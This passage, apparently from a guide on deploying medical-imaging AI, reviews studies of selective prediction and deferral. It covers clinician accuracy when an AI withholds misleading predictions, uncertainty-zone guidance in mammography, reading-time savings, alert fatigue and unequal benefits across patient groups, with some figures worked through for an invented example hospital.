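Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the simulations' assumption that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would without AI. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states the same kind of task as in the 2023 heatmap experiment, using 45 real cases. For each patient, the clinicians judged three possible causes of acute respiratory failure separately and chose treatments.

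Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. A random 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them. The team picked these 28 predictions by hand from a total of 135, and the AI was right on about 10% of them. The table covers only the conditions that those 28 predictions were about.

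| Measure | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed-diagnosis rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, though they made fewer false-positive diagnoses. Missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms (from 39% to 46%), which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant.

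The effect could be large enough to matter for the invented cohort's uncertain scans, which come from 250 diseased patients and 550 healthy ones. With the experiment's error rates, a simulation based on unaided reading would predict 98 missed findings and 149 false positives. Clinicians who knew that the model had deferred would miss 115 findings and raise 116 false positives. The primary model alone missed 50 findings and raised 300 false positives on the same scans. The experiment's cases were unusually hard, so clinicians might do much better on ordinary scans, but a hospital can't assume that deferral reduces missed findings.

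### Why silence can look like a negative result

When a model defers a case, a clinician may assume that it would have reported pneumonia if the patient had it. Triage tools that send alerts only for positive results reinforce this assumption. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent it by requiring clinicians to confirm, before continuing, that the model might have predicted either the presence or absence of the condition in a deferred case. The team can't be sure that everyone kept this in mind.

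A deferral should usually make a clinician more suspicious of disease rather than less. In the invented cohort, 31% of the uncertain scans show the disease, compared with 10% of all scans. In the experiment, about half of the withheld conditions were present, compared with about a third of all conditions.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The screen still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions, so a high score for heart failure may have drawn attention away from a withheld prediction for pneumonia. Clinicians also rated cases with withheld predictions slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, versus 1.17 without AI). They may have switched to slower, more analytical reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

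Physician assistants and nurse practitioners seemed more easily misled than physicians. Their accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when they saw the bad predictions, compared with 6 for physicians, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. Both groups missed more diagnoses when the AI withheld its answer than when they had no AI.

The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients or after more training. It also favored deferral, because the team knew which predictions were wrong. A system that relies on the primary model's confidence would withhold many correct predictions and still show the errors the model makes with high confidence.

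### Telling radiologists when to rely on themselves

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study with more encouraging results, presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. The system divides mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should use their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity didn't change significantly.

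The negative predictive value without AI was 66.4%, so roughly half of the test cases must have been cancers. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the value would be above 99%. The article doesn't give separate results for the uncertain zone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists missed more cancers there, as Jabbour and colleagues' results would suggest.

A hospital can also do the reverse and have the AI decide cases when the *radiologist* is uncertain. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested this among other ways of combining the two. The study's four readers had two to five years of experience and a sensitivity of 54.8% without AI. With AI, the reported sensitivity was up to 83.9%. More experienced readers would have less to gain, and the test left out cases that experts had originally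 rated "probably benign", which are among the hardest to judge.

### Reading time, alert fatigue and unequal benefits

Deferral saves a smaller share of reading time than of cases, because the AI handles the cases that are quickest to read. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for suspicious ones. Normal-tagged examinations made up 59% of those read with AI but only about 46% of the reading time. At 99 seconds each, the 2,233 examinations with alerts took about 61 hours to read, or 18 minutes for each cancer found.

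Alert fatigue was probably not a problem in Germany, because each radiologist who used the viewer received only about one alert a month on average. The invented hospital's audit would flag 8% of scans, about nine times the share that triggered an alert in Germany, and more than half of its flags would be on correct predictions. Reviewers who keep finding that the model was right may start to approve its answers without looking closely. Alerts in Germany were too rare to show whether this would happen.

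Some patients also benefit less than others. In the English mammograms, the AI's specificity for women over 70 was much lower than the human reader's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, even though age wasn't one of its inputs, and recovered much of the lost specificity. But it still did no better than the reader alone, so a screening program might get equally good results by having its radiologists read this group's mammograms without it.

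In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Two radiologists would still read these women's mammograms, while more of the other women would have no radiologist look at theirs. This protects the younger women with dense breasts from the AI's confident errors, but it helps them only if the radiologists read their mammograms well. Konuk and colleagues found that doctors also make more errors on cases where a model is uncertain, which is a reason to measure the results separately for each group.
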